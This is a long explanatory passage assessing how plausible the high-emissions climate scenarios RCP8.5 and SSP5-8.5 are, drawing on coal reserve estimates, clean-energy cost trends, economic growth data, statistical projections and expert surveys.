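The claim about the past has held up fairly well, because most of the total consists of fossil emissions from years when the world did follow RCP8.5 closely. But the cumulative total is an undemanding test, because it responds slowly to changes in annual emissions. Schwalm and his co-authors pointed out that pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would lower it by less than 1%. They offered this as a sign that their result was robust, but it also means that the largest annual drop on record barely shows up in the total. The world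 has emitted roughly 800 billion tonnes of CO2 since 2005, so with fossil emissions 8 billion tonnes a year below RCP8.5, the gap between the cumulative totals now grows by only about one percentage point a year.

The projections have done much worse. Schwalm's group extended a rising trend in land-use emissions in a straight line to 2050, but the Global Carbon Budget has since revised its land-use figures, and from its 2021 edition onward they show a decline instead. In the 2026 edition, land-use emissions average 4.9 billion tonnes a year over 2016–2025, about 21% less than in the decade before. Land-use estimates are still uncertain and vary from year to year. Emissions will probably rise from about 4.4 billion tonnes in 2025 to 5.1 billion in 2026, mainly because El Niño has dried out peatlands and forests in south-east Asia. But the trend would now reverse only if the estimates were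 revised again or deforestation actually increased.

The IEA's outlook has also changed. In its 2025 edition, emissions stay near today's level if governments keep only their current policies, and fall by about 1% a year if announced policies take effect. Even with only current policies, fossil emissions in 2050 are around 38 billion tonnes, slightly below the level in RCP4.5 and about half that in RCP8.5. RCP8.5 would be the best match only if warming soils and forests released enough carbon to make up this very large difference.

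Carbon dioxide concentrations are in some ways the fairest test of the scenarios, because instruments measure them directly and the result doesn't depend on how deforestation is counted. The 2026 level of 427.7 parts per million is nearer to RCP4.5 than to RCP8.5. But the two scenarios are still only about 10 parts per million apart, so using RCP8.5 to study the 2030s is not a serious error.

Hausfather and Peters suggested in *Nature* that global coal use had probably peaked, but coal emissions are still rising, by a projected 0.6% in 2026. Growth in fossil emissions has slowed but not stopped, and they rose by about 1% in 2025. Total emissions have stayed nearly flat partly because land-use emissions fell, and Hausfather and Peters themselves regarded land-use emissions as the least certain part of the record.

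### Filtering scenarios by recent emissions

In 2022 Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie compared the scenarios in the IPCC's database with two benchmarks, observed emissions so far and the IEA's projection to 2050. They kept only the scenarios whose growth rate for fossil and industrial CO2 emissions between 2005 and 2050 was within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points a year of the benchmarks. Over 45 years, a difference of 0.3 points a year puts emissions about 14% above or below the benchmark. RCP8.5, in which fossil emissions grow by about 2% a year until 2050, is far outside these limits. The remaining scenarios had central warming estimates of 2–3°C in 2100, with a median of 2.2°C.

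In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) repeated the exercise with emissions up to 2025, the IEA's 2025 outlook and the newer database from the IPCC's sixth assessment. The median fell to 2.1°C, and no scenario that passed had a median above 3°C. The 2022 study appeared in the journal *Environmental Research Letters*, while Pielke, one of its three authors, published the update in his own newsletter.

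The new median depends heavily on which IEA projection is the benchmark. It is 2.1°C if the benchmark assumes that governments carry out their announced policies, and 2.7°C if it assumes they keep only current ones. With the IEA's 2021 outlook and emissions data ending in 2020, as in the original study, the updated analysis gives 2.4°C instead of the 2.2°C published in 2022. So the published 2.2°C and the new 2.1°C are not directly comparable, and the difference between them is much smaller than the 0.6°C between the medians from the two current benchmarks. The filter covers 45 years, of which 25 are still in the future, and for those years it tests whether a scenario agrees with the IEA's projection.

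This also limits what the method can show about high emissions. CMIP7 High is consistent with observations to date. The filter would exclude it if its emissions grew faster than the IEA projects, but those projections don't include the worldwide policy rollback that the scenario assumes. The finding that no plausible scenario exceeds 3°C therefore depends on governments not retreating from their current policies.

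The median also depends on which scenarios the database contains. More than half of the scenarios that the IPCC's sixth assessment sorted by warming stay below about 2°C, because researchers wrote most of them to study how to cut emissions. A scenario with flat emissions until 2050 is likely to come from a study in which climate policy then tightens, so its emissions fall steeply after 2050. If researchers had written more scenarios in which emissions stay flat, the same filter would give a higher median. Pielke found a substantially similar result with the older database from the fifth assessment. This suggests that the choice of edition matters little, but both databases come from the same modelling community, which wrote scenarios for much the same purposes.

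A scenario that closely matches recent emissions may not match emissions over the rest of the century. A researcher who compared scenarios with observed emissions in 2012 would probably have kept RCP8.5 and rejected RCP4.5, which now fits much better. Rejecting high-emissions scenarios today could be the opposite mistake if emissions growth picked up again.

CO2 emissions in SSP5-8.5 add up to 7,600 billion tonnes by 2100, an average of around 100 billion tonnes a year, which is more than twice the 2026 record. Starting from today's 43 billion tonnes a year, total emissions would have to grow by about 2% a year until 2100 to reach that sum. That is faster than the 1.7% a year of 2006–2015, when emissions were still close to RCP8.5. If emissions instead kept growing at the 0.3% a year of the past decade, they would add up to roughly 3,700 billion tonnes by 2100. That is close to the total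 in CMIP7 High, so the world could reach that scenario's emissions without returning to rapid growth if it never started cutting them.

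## Coal supply, clean-energy costs and economic growth

Whether CO2 emissions could keep growing by about 2% a year, as SSP5-8.5 requires, depends on how many people there are, how much they earn, how much energy they use and which fuels supply it. The Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, multiplies the four together:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

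The identity is true by definition, because income and energy cancel out and leave emissions. It shows what a scenario requires of each factor, but it can't predict anything. Researchers call the last two factors energy intensity and carbon intensity.

### What SSP5-8.5 requires

The table applies the identity to the world in 2025 and to SSP5-8.5 in 2100. The population and income for 2100 come from Kriegler and colleagues, and the energy use, 250 gigajoules per person, from Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*. Income in 2025 is a rough estimate, made by extending the 2010 figure from the SSP5 study by actual growth since then.

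| | 2025 | SSP5-8.5 in 2100 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.2 billion | 7.4 billion | 0.9 |
| Income per person (2005 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | about $13,000 | about $135,000 | 10 |
| Energy per dollar of income (megajoules) | about 5.6 | about 1.85 | 0.33 |
| CO2 per gigajoule of energy (kilograms) | about 64 | about 68 | 1.06 |
| CO2 emissions (billion tonnes a year) | 38.4 | 126 | 3.3 |

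The 2025 total covers only emissions from fossil fuels and industry, but it is comparable to the SSP5-8.5 total for 2100 because land-use emissions in that scenario fall to about zero by then.

Income grows ten-fold, or about 3.1% a year, and drives nearly all of the rise in emissions, though better efficiency cancels two-thirds of its effect. Energy use per dollar falls by about 1.5% a year, faster than the historical average of about 1%, so the efficiency assumption isn't pessimistic.

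Carbon intensity barely changes in the table, but it has a large effect on emissions. If it fell by just 1% a year, the same rich world would emit about 56 billion tonnes in 2100 instead of 126 billion. To keep carbon intensity at today's level for 75 years, the world would have to keep building fossil fuel plants as fast as its energy use grows and burn far more coal once oil and gas became expensive.

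### Why the models return to coal

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, of the University of British Columbia, argued that this return to coal came from how modellers treated fossil fuel supplies. Their argument starts from the difference between reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that companies or governments have explored and consider worth extracting at today's prices and with today's technology. Resources are the rest, including coal that is too deep or too expensive to mine and coal that geologists only suspect exists.

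Coal resources are far larger than coal reserves. IAMC's *Fossil energy resources*, a documentation page for a successor of the model behind RCP8.5, lists reserves of 17–21 zettajoules and resources of 291–435 zettajoules. One zettajoule of coal would last the world about six years at the current rate. In RCP8.5, the world burns around 40 zettajoules of coal this century. That is about twice the reserves but only about a tenth of the resources, so the scenario's plausibility depends on how much of the resources people could ever mine at a reasonable price.

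Many modelling teams took their estimates of fossil fuel supply from a 1997 paper by the energy analyst Hans-Holger Rogner. He noticed that oil and gas reserves had stayed at roughly 30–50 years of production for decades, because companies kept replacing what they extracted. He inferred that resources, the deposits not yet counted as reserves, would eventually become reserves. Extraction also gets cheaper with practice, by 1% a year he estimated, so oil that costs $40 a barrel to extract today would cost about $24 in 50 years. He then applied this entire future cost reduction at once and ranked all the world's oil, gas and coal by the resulting cost.

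By this estimate, a huge amount of coal is available at prices not much higher than in the 1990s. Energy demand keeps growing in these scenarios, so the models project a shift to coal once cheap oil and gas run out.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi made four objections:

- Coal use per person has been roughly steady since the 1920s, apart from a rise caused by China's expansion in the 2000s. Yet 98% of the baselines collected for the IPCC's fifth assessment include a long period of growth in coal use per person.
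- Nobody had tested the 1% gain against data on coal. Rogner himself described part of his assumption as a target for improvement and not a record of past trends.
- Companies have little reason to look for oil that they won't sell for 50 years, so known oil always seems to run out in a few decades. Coal seams are easier to map, and the known deposits seem to last for centuries. When a modeller extends both lists to 2100, coal wins partly because people have counted more of it. In the baselines, coal does start to gain on oil between about 2030 and 2050, roughly when today's oil reserves would run out.
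- Earlier forecasts of a return to coal were wrong. In the 1970s an early version of the model behind RCP8.5 produced scenarios in which the world made 10–30 million barrels of liquid fuel from coal a day by 2030. In 2017 coal supplied much less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel.

They concluded that RCP8.5 and similar scenarios were "exceptionally unlikely". The point about oil is the most convincing of the four, because it explains why so many independent models made the same choice. The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because coal use did eventually catch up with the lower of the two 1970s scenarios, owing to a rise in China's use that few people had foreseen.

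### Shrinking reserves

If Rogner was right, rising prices should have turned more coal into reserves. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, an earlier working paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), checked this and found that coal prices and production both roughly doubled after 2000, but reserves fell by about 15%. Mining accounts for up to 80% of that fall, and the rest came mostly from better information and stricter definitions.

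Estimates of the world's coal reserves in the late 1980s implied that burning them all would release more than 4,400 billion tonnes of CO2. By 2015 the figure had fallen below about 1,500 billion. In the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, coal emits about 3,800 billion tonnes, which is within the older estimate but more than double the newer one.

Much of the older total was coal that nobody could profitably mine. Some was under cities or in seams too thin or broken for modern machinery, and some national figures counted everything in the ground. When the US Geological Survey reassessed American coal, it found that in some regions companies could mine less than half of the earlier estimate, and only 10% at a profit. Germany's reserves fell by 90%, partly because its coal did not suit modern equipment.

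### Could more coal, or gas, fill the gap?

Defenders of high-coal scenarios can reply that reserves are no better than resources as an upper limit on future coal use. If reserves are about 20 zettajoules, converting 4% to 8% of resources into reserves would be enough to supply RCP8.5. A country with a century of known coal reserves has no reason to pay for more surveys, so low reserves may reflect a lack of exploration. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi recommended that modellers use only reserves, but assuming no future discoveries or improvements is also a strong assumption.

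Extraction technology might improve too. The main candidate is underground coal gasification, in which operators partially burn coal in the seam and pump out the gas. By one 1985 estimate, it could increase reserves by up to 300%. But engineers first proposed it in 1868, most trials have lasted only days or weeks, and several have contaminated groundwater. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi thought including it in a baseline was no more justified than including nuclear fusion.

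The estimated chance of reaching RCP8.5 depends heavily on which coal estimates are used. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues put the chance at 12%, giving equal weight to assessments of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that leaving out the outdated assessments would reduce it to virtually zero. That goes too far, because it assumes that current estimates will hold for the rest of the century, and estimates have changed by two-thirds in 25 years.

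Even if coal did run short, other fuels could replace it. In their 2016 paper Ritchie and Dowlatabadi took RCP8.5 and limited its coal to current reserves, which left 27 zettajoules of demand to meet. They then calculated CO2 emissions from fossil fuels over the century for several replacements:

| What replaces the missing coal | Fossil CO2, 2000–2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original RCP8.5) | 7,200 |
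| Gas | 6,100 |
| Renewables | 4,950 |
| Greater efficiency | 4,600 |

Replacing the coal with gas cuts emissions by only 15%, which reduces warming by roughly 0.4°C. There might be enough gas, since the IAMC puts reserves of shale gas and other unconventional gas at 20–67 zettajoules, and the resources are larger. But RCP8.5 already uses 17 zettajoules of unconventional gas and 21 of unconventional oil, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi doubted that the world could produce much more. They also pointed out that energy would cost more without cheap coal, so people would use less energy.

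A shortage of coal would make RCP8.5 much less likely, but it would not rule out high emissions. The price of coal probably matters more than the quantity, because there is almost certainly enough in the ground for RCP8.5, but it would have to compete with other sources of power.

### Coal use today

The world is burning more coal than ever, though use has nearly stopped growing. According to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), demand rose by 0.3% in 2025 to 8.84 billion tonnes and will rise by 1.2% in 2026 to 8.94 billion. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025) reported that growth had slowed every year since the rebound from the pandemic, from 7.7% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2024. A five-fold increase by 2100 would require growth of about 2.2% a year.

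China uses more than 56% of the world's coal, and its power stations alone use about a third of the world's total. Its coal demand didn't change in 2025. China and India both generated less electricity from coal than the year before, the first time in half a century that both had fallen in the same year. In China, renewables more than covered the growth in electricity demand. In India, a long monsoon increased hydropower and reduced the need for cooling, so the fall there is weak evidence of a long-term trend. The IEA expects India's coal demand to grow by 4.2% in 2026.

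Support from the Trump administration, which has delayed the retirement of coal plants, helped raise US coal use by more than 9.5% in 2025, along with higher gas prices and strong electricity demand. The IEA still expects US coal use to fall by 7% in 2026, because gas is cheap there and renewables are expanding.

The IEA had expected world coal demand to fall slightly in 2026, but the conflict in the Middle East cut shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas prices rose, and power companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and elsewhere switched to coal. High oil prices also led Chinese companies to make more chemicals from coal. Coal also replaces expensive oil and gas in the high-emissions scenarios, but here the switch added only about 1% to demand. IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026) suggests that demand could fall in 2027 if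 gas shipments recover and rise again if they don't.

The IEA's figures fit a plateau in coal use better than a decline or a return to growth. But burning nearly 9 billion tonnes a year still emits a great deal of CO2, and world use also looked fairly flat in the 1990s, shortly before China's boom.

### Cheaper solar, wind and batteries

Clean-energy costs have changed more than anything else since modellers built RCP8.5. Many forecasts use a learning curve, or experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time total production doubles. Six doublings cut the cost by 74% at a learning rate of 20%, but by only 47% at 10%, the highest rate that Riahi and colleagues allowed for renewables in RCP8.5.

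Solar capacity has doubled about six times since 2010, from around 40 gigawatts to nearly 3,000. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and that electricity from new onshore wind cost 3.4 cents. On average, both were cheaper than electricity from the cheapest new fossil fuel plant. Surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF show a similar fall in the price of lithium-ion battery packs, to a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

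High-emissions scenarios missed most of the fall in solar costs. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) compared the cost of building solar plants, relative to coal plants, in RCP8.5 and in the IEA's outlook, and found that RCP8.5 assumed far too high a cost for solar. The same bias appears in other models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010–2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

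Way and his co-authors then extended the historical learning curves to make their own forecasts, with a range of error based on how well the method would have worked in the past. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) had found that this approach worked reasonably well for 51 products and technologies. Way's team compared a rapid switch to clean energy with continued reliance on fossil fuels, and found that the rapid switch would probably be cheaper by trillions of dollars, even before counting any benefit to the climate. Coal, oil and gas have not become cheaper in the same way, and cost about as much as they did a century ago after adjusting for inflation.

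In these forecasts, the researchers chose how fast each technology would spread and calculated the cost from the learning curve, so the study shows that a quick transition could be cheap but not that countries will make one. Even with cheap solar panels, grids need storage and new power lines, steel and cement still depend largely on coal, and governments can protect existing coal plants from competition. Coal use reached a record in 2025, although solar was cheaper than ever.

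Even so, falling clean-energy costs are strong evidence against RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in particular. Both assume that coal will be made into liquid fuel, but there is much less reason to do this when cheap batteries let people drive without it. Planes, ships and chemical plants are harder to electrify, but they use much less oil than road vehicles.

Clean-energy costs would also stay low if policy changed. A government can cancel subsidies for solar panels, but the factories and the knowledge of how to make them cheaply would remain. In SSP5-8.5, renewables improve slowly because the public doesn't accept them and governments don't support them. At least for solar, wind and batteries, too much improvement has already happened for that to be possible.

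### Has the economy grown as fast as the scenarios assumed?

Burgess, Pielke and colleagues used the Kaya identity to find out why emissions had been lower than the baselines projected. They compared growth in each of the identity's factors from 2005 to 2017 with the baselines written for the IPCC's fifth assessment and with the newer SSPs. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the older baselines and 73% of the newer ones.

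Up to 2017, emissions were below the baselines mainly because income per person grew more slowly than projected in nearly every region, not because solar was cheap. Population and global energy intensity closely matched the projections, and carbon intensity was only slightly lower. For the years to 2040, the comparison with the IEA's outlook suggests that carbon intensity is a key reason for the gap, because the IEA expected much less coal use than the baselines did.

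The financial crisis of 2008–2009 explains nearly all of the projection error for rich countries. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, growth was below projections in other years too, and Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and the Venezuelan inflation crisis. They argue that forecasters tend to be overoptimistic because they leave out future recessions and upheavals, which hurt economies more than booms help them. They also mention ageing populations, public debt and damage from climate change.

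*Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence* describes a pattern in which growth speeds up and then slows as a region becomes rich. If this pattern continues, average income in 2100 will be well below the level in SSP5-8.5, and poor countries will catch up more slowly.

Other economists expect faster growth. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) surveyed experts on long-run growth, and the upper end of the answers was above even the highest baselines. Schwalm's group cited the same paper's estimate of the chance of exceeding RCP8.5. Burgess and colleagues accept that income could catch up with the scenarios by 2100, though probably not by 2040. Twelve years is also a short period from which to judge a century of growth, and those years included a global recession.

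Statistical projections put growth in world income per person at about 1–3% a year until 2100, so the 3.1% in SSP5-8.5 is around the top of the range. At 2% a year, with the same energy and carbon intensity, the Kaya calculation gives emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2100 instead of 126 billion. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a slower-growing economy replaces old power stations, cars and buildings less often, and efficiency improves more slowly.

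This link between the factors also makes it hard to say whether faster growth would lead to high emissions. Richer people use more energy, especially in countries where many still use little. But richer countries can also afford to replace coal plants early, and they spend more on research. RCP8.5 has much slower growth than SSP5-8.5 and still reaches about the same forcing. Burgess and colleagues argue that fast growth alone would not make the highest scenarios plausible, because the economy would also have to be as carbon-intensive as if the world had gone back to coal.

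## Probabilities from statistical models and expert surveys

Nobody knows how fast incomes will grow or how soon clean energy will replace coal, but several research teams have estimated the probability that the world will reach or exceed RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. Their estimates range from 0.02% to more than 35%.

The studies estimated different things. Some calculated the chance of matching a scenario's annual emissions in 2100, others its total emissions over the century or its CO2 concentration. Several assumed that governments would add no climate policy, so their probabilities are conditional on that assumption. An unconditional probability also allows for policy getting stronger or weaker. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the unconditional one, which is harder to estimate because it requires guessing what governments will do for 75 years.

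### The 35% estimate

The highest figure comes from a study of economic growth. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of expert economists with a statistical method that identifies long-run trends and swings in past growth. Both showed much more uncertainty about future growth than climate studies usually assume. In the median forecast, income per person grows by about 2% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

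Over 90 years, small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in income. At 2% a year, average income in 2100 is about six times its 2010 level. It is 16 times that level if growth is one standard deviation higher, and little more than double if growth is one standard deviation lower. The economists worked with several modelling teams to estimate what this range would mean for emissions, and found a more than 35% chance that concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5.

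In *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a University of Illinois press release, Christensen said that faster growth probably means faster-growing emissions "in the absence of meaningful climate policy". The 35% is therefore an estimate for a world without much climate policy, which already didn't describe the real world in 2018.

A 35% chance looks high even for such a world. If only growth varied, that figure would mean that growth above roughly 2.5% a year is enough to exceed RCP8.5. But the Kaya calculation for SSP5-8.5, with growth cut to 2.5%, gives only about 75 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, well short of RCP8.5, even if emissions per unit of energy stay at today's level. For the chance to reach 35%, the economy would have to use more energy or emit more carbon per dollar than this calculation assumes, and a survey of growth economists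 provides no evidence on either.

### Limits on fuel and two centuries of data

Capellán-Pérez and colleagues (2016) varied the supply of fuel instead of growth. They ran GCAM, a detailed energy model, with many different estimates of how much coal, oil and gas people could ever extract, and assumed no climate policy. This produced the 12% chance of reaching RCP8.5 that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised for relying on old coal assessments. GCAM takes too long to run for researchers to vary every input at once, so they vary a few and fix the rest. In this study, the amount of coal affected the result most. The study can help assess whether there is enough coal to reach RCP8.5, but not whether people would still want to burn it.

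Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, built a model small enough to run millions of times. It has one world population, one world economy and four energy technologies: a pre-industrial one with no fossil emissions, one for coal, one for oil and gas, and one for renewables and nuclear power. Each new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. They fitted the model to data on population, income and fossil emissions from 1820 to 2019, then ran the versions that matched the data forward to 2100. They assumed no climate policy beyond policies whose effects were already in the data.

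The median estimate of total emissions for 2020–2100 was 2,200 billion tonnes of CO2, with a 90% range of 1,500–3,000 billion. Changing the estimate of remaining fossil fuels barely changed the median, but the top of the range varied from 2,600 to 3,400 billion. SSP5-8.5, at about 7,700 billion tonnes, and SSP3-7.0, at about 5,300 billion, are far above the range.

An earlier version of the same study, *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2019), had a median of about 4,400 billion tonnes, twice that of the later version, and a range of roughly 2,600 to 6,600 billion. SSP3-7.0 was inside the range for annual emissions in 2100, and SSP5-8.5 had a chance of less than 1%.

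The team had changed several inputs, including the fuel estimates, but one new rule probably made most of the difference. The published version kept only runs in which coal supplied 20–30% of the world's energy in 2019 and zero-carbon sources supplied 10–20%, close to their actual shares. Without this rule, a run could match two centuries of emissions but get today's energy mix badly wrong, for example with coal below 10% in 2020. Two hundred years of data on population, income and emissions had left a wide range of projections, which the rule narrowed considerably. In 90% of the remaining runs, zero-carbon sources reach half of total energy between 2057 and 2086.

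The published result for SSP5-8.5 is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The model does not let coal regain a share of the energy market once it has lost it, but SSP5-8.5 describes a return to coal, so the scenario's near-zero odds partly reflect that assumption. The team also tested the method by fitting it only to data from before 1900 and using it to predict the years up to 2019. The test runs missed the rapid rise in emissions after 2000, which was largely due to China's coal boom. The model would also miss a similar surge in India or Africa, especially since it treats the world as one economy.

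The results also depend on the years of data used. Using only data from 1950 onwards gave the team faster growth and higher emissions by 2100, because it left out the earlier slumps. With the full record, income per person grows by less than 2% a year, well below the rate in Christensen's survey.

The statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021) fitted trends in the Kaya factors for each country, rather than for the world as a single economy, and projected them with a Bayesian model that gives a range of probable futures. In their median forecast, income grows by 1.8% a year and carbon per dollar falls by 1.9%, so emissions per person hardly change. Srikrishnan and colleagues report median total emissions of 2,100 billion tonnes for 2015–2100 if countries keep their Paris pledges and continue cutting at a steady pace. Their earlier version gave roughly 3,100 billion tonnes without the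 pledges, which is still well under half of SSP5-8.5's total.

These two forecasts extend past trends in carbon per dollar, which mostly reflect gradual efficiency gains and shifts from wood to coal to oil and gas. No earlier power source became as cheap as solar has in so short a time, so this method will tend to overestimate emissions if solar and batteries keep spreading. It can just as easily underestimate them if something else unprecedented happens, such as a huge new source of electricity demand.

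Huard and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, pooled five sets of probabilistic runs that other researchers had produced with four integrated assessment models, and asked how often the emissions in those runs matched each scenario. To make this comparison, they first used climate models' results to work out what emissions would have produced each scenario's CO2 concentrations.

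They found SSP5-8.5 unlikely after mid-century, but the four models disagreed on which scenario was most likely. They also warned that the models covered different sources of emissions and were run without a common set of instructions. With so few models, the results give at most a rough ranking.

### Estimates that allow for changes in policy

The most widely used unconditional estimate came from an American attempt to price the damage from a tonne of CO2. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), working with the Washington research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), needed projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300, with probabilities. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022) explains that the price has to reflect the best estimate of future emissions, including the effect of any climate policy that governments are likely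 to adopt later. The team could not get that estimate from past data, so they surveyed experts.

In July and August 2021 the RFF team interviewed ten experts for about two hours each and asked for ranges of future emissions, taking into account how technology and policy might change. The team also asked questions whose answers it already knew, and gave more weight to experts whose ranges contained the right answers about as often as they should. One expert declined this test, and the team included that person only when weighting everyone equally. The team combined the experts' judgments with projections of population and income to produce 10,000 possible futures.

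Sarofim and colleagues compared these futures with the standard scenarios. Emissions in the median future total about 2,500 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and 2100, slightly less than in SSP2-4.5. The table shows how many of the 10,000 futures exceed each of the higher scenarios.

| Scenario | Annual CO2 emissions in 2100 | Total CO2 emissions, 2020–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP2-4.5 | 66% | 41% |
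| SSP4-6.0 | 42% | 26% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The 0.03% and 0.02% figures represent three and two of the 10,000 futures. Ten interviews are too few to show whether the true chance is one in 3,000 or one in 300, and small changes in how the team drew the extreme end of the distribution would change these figures several-fold. The 1–2% estimate for SSP3-7.0 is more reliable, though it also depends on the judgment of ten people.

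The chance of reaching the forcing of RCP8.5 is about 0.5%, almost 20 times the chance of reaching its emissions, because land and ocean may absorb less CO2 than expected.

In May 2026, Sarofim, who led that comparison, called the RFF projections outdated in *Certainties and Uncertainties* (Sarofim 2026). He wrote that renewables and energy storage had improved faster than the experts expected in 2021, though he knew of no better set of projections for the purpose. If he is right about the direction, the highest scenarios are now even less likely.

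*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore et al., 2022) models policy itself instead of asking experts about it. In the model, the weather and conversations with others shape people's opinions, those opinions put pressure on governments, and policies make clean technology cheaper, which makes further policy easier. Moore and colleagues identified five groups among 100,000 simulated futures, with warming in 2100 between 1.8°C and 3.6°C. Even the group with the least climate action stayed well below the roughly 4.6°C of SSP5-8.5. The strengths of these feedbacks are hard to measure, and the team could use observations to pin down only some of them. The model is therefore better evidence that public opinion and policy can reinforce each other than for any particular probability.

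The newest attempts are from the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) starts from economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of CO2. Higher estimates justify faster emissions cuts, and the two are closely linked in the paper's model. A cost of $250 a tonne corresponds to cutting about 70% of emissions within ten years, while at $50 the cuts are about a fifth as fast.

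Governments have never followed economists' advice on carbon prices, so the team shifted the whole distribution down until its average matched today's prices. As a check, they also built a distribution from very few assumptions using maximum entropy, a technique that finds the most spread-out distribution that fits a set of constraints. The constraints were today's carbon price and the assumption that the world won't spend more on cutting emissions than it does on health care (8–10% of income). The results were similar, and the upper end of the warming range was nearly the same in every variant.

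The journal version of *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026) concluded that a forcing of 8.5 W/m² has a low probability but still belongs in studies of extreme risks. It also estimated a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C of warming by 2100, which is more pessimistic than most recent work. One reason may be that its method represents all climate policy by a carbon price. Many climate policies are not carbon prices, including the subsidies and purchase guarantees that helped make solar power cheap and the bans and standards that push out coal and petrol cars.

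### What surveyed experts expected

Surveys show that expert opinion has changed quickly. In 2015 the economist Robert Pindyck asked 534 scientists who had published on climate change how fast emissions would grow over the next 50 years if governments took no further steps to reduce them. The average answer was 2.3% a year, enough to triple emissions by 2065. Venmans and Carr (2022), in *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, point out that this is consistent with treating RCP8.5 as business as usual. Total CO2 emissions have actually grown by about 0.3% a year over the past decade.

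In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Ho, Budescu, van Vuuren and colleagues analysed the answers of 66 experts recruited at three meetings of energy and climate modellers in 2016 and 2017. When people are asked directly for the chance of each of several outcomes, their answers often add up to more than 100%. The team therefore split possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and had each expert compare them two at a time, 15 pairs in all, by sliding a bar to show how much more likely one was than the other. They used these comparisons to calculate each expert's full probability distribution.

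The experts were told to assume that "climate policies would be mild, at best". Their median answers at the three meetings were 54, 71 and 68 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100. At the last two meetings, the experts also gave estimates that took the 2015 Paris Agreement into account, and the medians fell to 57 and 46 billion. All five medians are well above today's emissions and well below the 126 billion of SSP5-8.5. Only three of the 66 experts gave a median within the range that models produced for the SSP5 storyline, and none gave a higher one.

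An expert with a median estimate of 58 billion tonnes may still think 126 billion quite possible. The typical expert's distribution was wide, with the middle half covering about 52 billion tonnes. If it were a bell curve, it would give about a 4% probability to emissions above SSP5-8.5's level. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows that the survey supports calling such emissions "unlikely" under weak policy much better than it supports calling them "impossible".

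The experts also disagreed widely. Three gave medians below zero, meaning they expected the world to be removing more CO2 than it emitted, even with mild policies. A few others declined to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

Ho's team compared the experts' answers with six models from an exercise led by Kenneth Gillingham, one of Christensen's co-authors. The models' median for 2100 was 87 billion tonnes, against 58 billion for the experts. The team suggested that the experts may think alike because they read the same papers, or that the models may have produced too many extreme futures because they treated population and economic growth as unrelated. Women tend to have fewer children as countries get richer, so very high population and very high income seldom go together. If the models did produce too many extreme futures for this reason, that would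 also help explain why the models of that period made very high emissions look so likely.

Venmans and Carr, an economist and an insurance specialist, reviewed the published estimates and then chose their own weights for seven scenarios. They reasoned that emissions would most likely fall between the levels implied by current policies and those governments have pledged. They gave 15% to anything higher, with 10% for SSP4-6.0, 4% for SSP3-7.0 and 1% for SSP5-8.5. In their pessimistic version, SSP5-8.5 gets 2%. The weights are in their 2022 working paper. *Literature-informed likelihoods of future emissions and temperatures* (Venmans and Carr, 2024), the journal article, reaches the same general conclusion.

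They had several reasons for not going lower than 15%. Cutting emissions is expensive even under current policies, and countries sometimes drop their commitments when these become expensive, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. If the world starts leaving fossil fuels in the ground, producers may race to sell theirs first, which would lower prices. They also asked how well an economist in 1942 would have predicted today's population, technology and politics. In favor of a lower estimate, they cited the lasting fall in renewable costs and past forecasts, which had usually been too high.

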